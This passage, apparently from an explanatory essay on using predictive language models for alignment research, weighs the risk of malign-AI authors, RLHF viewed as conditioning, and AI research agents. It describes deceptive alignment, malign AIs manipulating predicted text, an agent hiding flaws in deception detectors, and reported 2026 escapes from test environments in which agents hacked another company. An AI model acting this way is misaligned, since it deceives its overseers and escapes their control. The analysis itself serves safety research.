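They also assume that the model is competent enough and that a human answer guarantees success. Either assumption may not hold for a real model. If the model could write a correct answer only 30% of the time, asking it would succeed about 30% of the time at a floor of 0.1%, not 99%. That is still better than a plan with a 10% chance of success, but worse than one with a 50% chance.

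They give a different example for the risk of running out of time, in which researchers expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect dangerous AI in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent and follow bell curves, the researchers have about an 8% chance of finishing first. Predicted research that saved them ten years would raise that chance to 50%, which would justify accepting up to an 84% risk of manipulation. Saving five more years would raise the chance to 76% but justify an extra risk of only 34%, and saving another five after that would justify an extra risk of 17%.

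The further behind researchers think they are, the more dangerous a prompt they can justify. This is worrying because forecasts of AI progress vary so much. A group that wrongly expects dangerous AI next year could convince itself to use a prompt that most others would consider reckless, and text from a malign AI might also harm people outside the group.

### Whether prediction helps only where the future was already safe

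If asking about a future date is safe only when the real future would be safe too, researchers could apparently just wait for the research, and predicting it would only get it to them sooner.

The numbers support this objection for a plain future date. In the running example, humans have a 20% chance of finding a full solution to alignment within 20 years if no malign AI interferes. Waiting 20 years gives a 13% chance of a human solution, a 33% chance of a malign AI, and a 53% chance of neither. A prompt that asks for the solution removes that last possibility, because the prediction then covers only worlds in which somebody wrote one. The chance that the answer comes from a human rises to 29%, and the chance that it comes from a malign AI rises to 71%. People who would be content to reach 2046 with alignment unsolved and no malign AI should prefer to wait.

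The comparison changes if the prompt describes a pause in AI development. With the pause from the running example, which has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of a human answer is 83% and the chance of a malign AI's is 17%. Both figures are better than those for waiting. The prompt can get this benefit even if no pause ever happens, whereas anyone relying on a real pause would have a 95% chance of not getting one.

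Predicted researchers also have an easier task than real ones, since they only have to write the solution down. james.lucassen and evhub point out that if a plan solves alignment in theory but destroys any chance of using the answer, it is terrible in reality but excellent in a prompt. For example, survivors of a nuclear war might have no way to build an AI with what they had learned, but someone reading the prediction in a world without the war might be able to.

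This reply works only if the model assigns a higher probability to a pause than to a hidden malign AI. It also doesn't apply to work whose value lies in carrying it out, such as getting governments to agree on a treaty.

### Human limits and careless users

Even when prediction is safe, it can only produce what people could have done without AI, which is called the max-human level. A rival using an equally large model without this limit could get further, at least until something went wrong.

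The requirement to predict humans also affects how the model reasons. Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps (*chain of thought*). Hubinger and colleagues think a predictive model can do this too, but trusting the steps means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting at each one. To keep the model predicting a trustworthy human, the steps have to look like that person's notes. The model might reason better in a different format, and a rival who trains for correct answers can let their model use one.

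Predicting a post from 2046 is very hard without intermediate steps, because the post might rest on 20 years of experiments and discarded ideas that never appear in the text. The model has to work out where they would have led before it can write the post.

Careless users are a harder problem, since the remedies protect only the people who use them. Hubinger and colleagues expect other developers to copy a training method that the leader has shown to work, because training a different kind of model would be an expensive gamble. That reason doesn't apply to prompts, since trying a different one costs almost nothing. Even a member of a careful team might ask the model about their future great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and end up reading text by a malign AI.

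Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers filter out obviously unsafe prompts and plan closely who uses the model and for what. They also think the first developer with a strong predictive model must use it to substantially lower the risk from AI before others catch up, which they call one of the largest difficulties with the approach. At the end of their post, james.lucassen and evhub leave open whether the whole subject is worth planning for if somebody else will almost certainly make a mistake before anyone can use their tactics.

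Some users would be malicious, not just careless. A prompt that describes a world where war prevented advanced AI, written to get alignment research, could also be used to get that world's weapon designs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to protect the model and, to some extent, the knowledge of what it can do. Misuse is a danger with any powerful AI, so the risk counts against this approach only where prediction makes new kinds of misuse possible.

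Acting on predictions has a less obvious drawback. If a developer keeps doing surprising things because a model recommended them, later models may assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI being behind events. The next unlikely prompt then starts from that higher probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few actions with broad effects to many narrow ones.

### What prediction has to offer against a fine-tuned assistant

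The obvious alternative is the kind of AI assistant that companies already sell. After the initial training on text, a developer *fine-tunes* the model, or trains it further towards the behavior the developer wants. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favors answers with high predicted ratings. Users can ask the resulting assistant directly for help with alignment research, without a prompt that presents the answer as text from 2046.

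Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), defended predictive models in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024). The post's main argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that its developer will deploy it, then pursues its own aims. This requires that, before the model has fully learned the goal its developer intended, it understands that it is in training and cares about what happens afterwards.

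Prediction makes both conditions less likely. The goal is simple enough to write as a short equation, so a model may learn it early. Each prediction can also be trained independently, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer now to do better later. The post calls this the easiest deceptive alignment problem known, but doesn't claim that it guarantees safety.

That advantage is the main reason to accept the remedies' drawbacks. It is lost if somebody adds a program that has the model propose actions and rate their predicted results, because that turns the predictor into an agent. According to the post, superhuman predictors and superhuman agents will therefore arrive at about the same time, the developer will have to choose the predictor, and the risk that they won't is perhaps the largest of all.

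One commenter on the post argued that prediction would have to beat RLHF and probably wouldn't. For prediction to offer anything extra, models would have to behave almost exactly like predictors, and the prompt writer would have to work out which world a prompt describes to the model, which is hard. A writer who instead tries prompts until the output looks good selects for results without understanding them, which the commenter considered much the same as reinforcement learning.

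Another problem the commenter raised is that a useful model probably has to understand to some degree that it is an AI. If a model treats the text as written by an AI, it may predict what a typical AI would write, and the commenter feared that its work would drop to the level of GPT-3.5. Most of the AI text in a model's training data presumably comes from weaker systems. Newer training data should reduce the drop by including better AI text, but it would also make an AI author more plausible.

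Hudson agreed with most of this for the models of the time, but expected larger models to be built regardless. Those models would be better at predicting manipulated observations and at influencing events through their predictions. RLHF would also become riskier, since a more capable model could be deceptively aligned. Studying predictive models would help with these dangers even if nobody used the models to get alignment research.

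The commenter answered with an example using two models that were then hypothetical. Suppose GPT-6, trained with every available method, could make safety research ten times faster. If careful prediction gets less out of a model, developers who insist on it may have to wait for GPT-8 to reach the same speed, and GPT-8 would be smarter and therefore more dangerous. The delay matters even though larger models are coming anyway, because the GPT-6 assistant would still have provided the help sooner. At the running example's rate, a four-year wait would carry about an 8% chance of a malign AI appearing in the meantime.

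This is a strong objection to using prediction as the main way to get research out of today's models, and few people now do so. Hudson reports in the post that even the paper's authors had mostly moved on to other work by 2024. But the objection doesn't remove the danger that the remedies address. Another commenter under the post still considered a predictor that predicts a deceptively aligned AI "a huge and important problem" for systems like present ones. An assistant that has kept some habits of the predictor it was built from might predict such an AI even if nobody asked it for text from a future date.

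### Whether reinforcement learning amounts to conditioning

How far that worry applies depends on what reinforcement learning does to a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues treat one form of it as another way to apply a conditional. That form rewards the model for good answers and penalizes it for moving away from its original predictions. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

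Let P(x) be the original probability of a text x, r(x) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of the training is a model that gives x a probability proportional to

P(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Training a model to be helpful is then like prompting it with an observation that the text's author is helpful.

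If that is right, the remedies still work on a fine-tuned model, but the reward also changes the odds of an AI author. Suppose texts by a malign AI earn one point more than texts by humans, perhaps because the AI is better at pleasing the people who rate them. Training then multiplies the odds of an AI author by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If a prompt had an AI share of 2.6% before this training, the share rises to 7% when β is 1, 59% when β is 0.25, and 99.8% when β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak enough, the reward almost entirely determines the AI share, and careful wording makes little difference.

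A reward that favored human texts by one point would cut the AI share just as sharply. But the people giving the rewards see only the text, not who the predicted author is, and a malign AI would write text that they like.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Hudson accepted, in reply to a comment on the last part of the paper's forum version, that reinforcement learning with the penalty only approximates Bayes' rule, and only after enough steps. How many steps a language model needs is an open question. If a developer stops early, uses a very weak penalty or leaves it out, the formula gives little information about the result.

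Experiments support a related claim, that conditioning can achieve some of what fine-tuning does. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes training a model from the start to predict internet text given a score for how well that text matches human preferences, so that a user can then ask for text with a good score. This worked best of the methods the researchers tried. It produced text that matched the preferences more often than fine-tuning afterwards did, and the models produced less bad output when testers tried to provoke it. The result shows that a developer can get preferred behavior by conditioning, but it doesn't show that a model trained the usual way has learned to condition.

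Google DeepMind found that example replies caused Gemini's confusion about dates, which is evidence against the conditioning view. Training on example replies isn't reinforcement learning, but it evidently changed how the model treats a date, which the remedies depend on most. An advocate of the conditioning view could answer that Gemini's replies are evidence of a writer who distrusts such dates. The view can explain nearly any result this way, which makes it hard to test.

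The escapes from test environments at OpenAI in 2026 are similarly ambiguous. A predictor that only tries to continue text well has no reason of its own to break into another company's computers, but it might predict an agent that would. Whether the models had their own reasons or were predicting such an agent, if the developer's training and instructions described a harmless author, that description did not guarantee harmless behavior.

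Hubinger and colleagues were uncertain in 2023 whether prediction is the best framework for models trained with RLHF, and the evidence since then gives little reason to be more confident. A prompt writer who needs the remedies to work as intended should use a version of the model from before any fine-tuning. That version lacks whatever ability the later training added, which may be a large part of what makes current models good at research.

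The commenter who criticized Hudson's post saw some value in a weaker form of the idea. If models still behave somewhat like predictors after reinforcement learning, developers could account for that in training. For example, they might check whether a reward favors text that looks as if an especially persuasive AI wrote it. This would supplement ordinary fine-tuning rather than replace it.

### AI agents that do the research openly

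AI companies have mostly taken the opposite approach to the remedies and let AI do research under its own name. *The Case for Predictive Models* contrasts prediction with the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to align a roughly human-level AI and have it do further alignment research. By 2026, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up the company's research. Much of that research makes AI more capable rather than safer, but the same AI agents can also work on safety.

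Unlike a predicted researcher, an agent can run a real experiment, see that it failed and change its approach. Its developer can also test that same agent before relying on it, whereas each run of a prediction may produce a different author, and a dangerous one may turn up only once in 40 runs.

That difference affects how the risks add up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent is malign. Reading more of its work doesn't increase that chance, because the same agent wrote all of it. Suppose also that training a model only to predict reduces the chance that it is malign to 5%, but each post it predicts adds a separate 2.6% risk of a malign author. The combined risk is then 7% after one post and 21% after seven, slightly higher than with the agent.

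These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the choice depends on. Prediction is the better choice if it makes the model itself much more trustworthy and readers need only a few answers. An agent is better if they need a lot of research, or if prediction makes deceptive alignment only a little less likely. The agent's errors are also more correlated, so if it is malign, all its work is suspect and having three copies vote won't help.

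The 20% could also be too low. Developers give agents access to computers, so an agent can do damage before anyone reads its research, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked another company. Alignment research makes this worse in one respect, because an agent that studies how to detect deception learns what the detectors look for. If it is malign, it could hide a flaw in the method its developer will use to check the next model. Jermyn's worry about alignment research from a hostile future applies equally to research from a hostile agent today.

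Agents can also produce results faster than people can check them. A team that accepts their work on trust has much the same problem as the reader of a predicted paper, except that the team knows an AI wrote the text. Readers who expect an AI author can keep the agent away from important systems and have people repeat its experiments, whereas a prompt writer who believes the author is human might be less careful.

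Prediction may be most competitive where it doesn't have to produce research. *The Case for Predictive Models* describes a person who makes plans, has a model predict what each plan would lead to, and judges the results for themselves. The model has to forecast better than people can, but it doesn't have to know what researchers will discover in 20 years. The plans could concern a new law or the release of a new AI. Hubinger and colleagues warn that people can't trust a prediction that the world will look fine after such a release, since a malign AI could arrange for it to look fine. A prediction of disaster is much easier to believe, and might persuade the developer not to release the AI.
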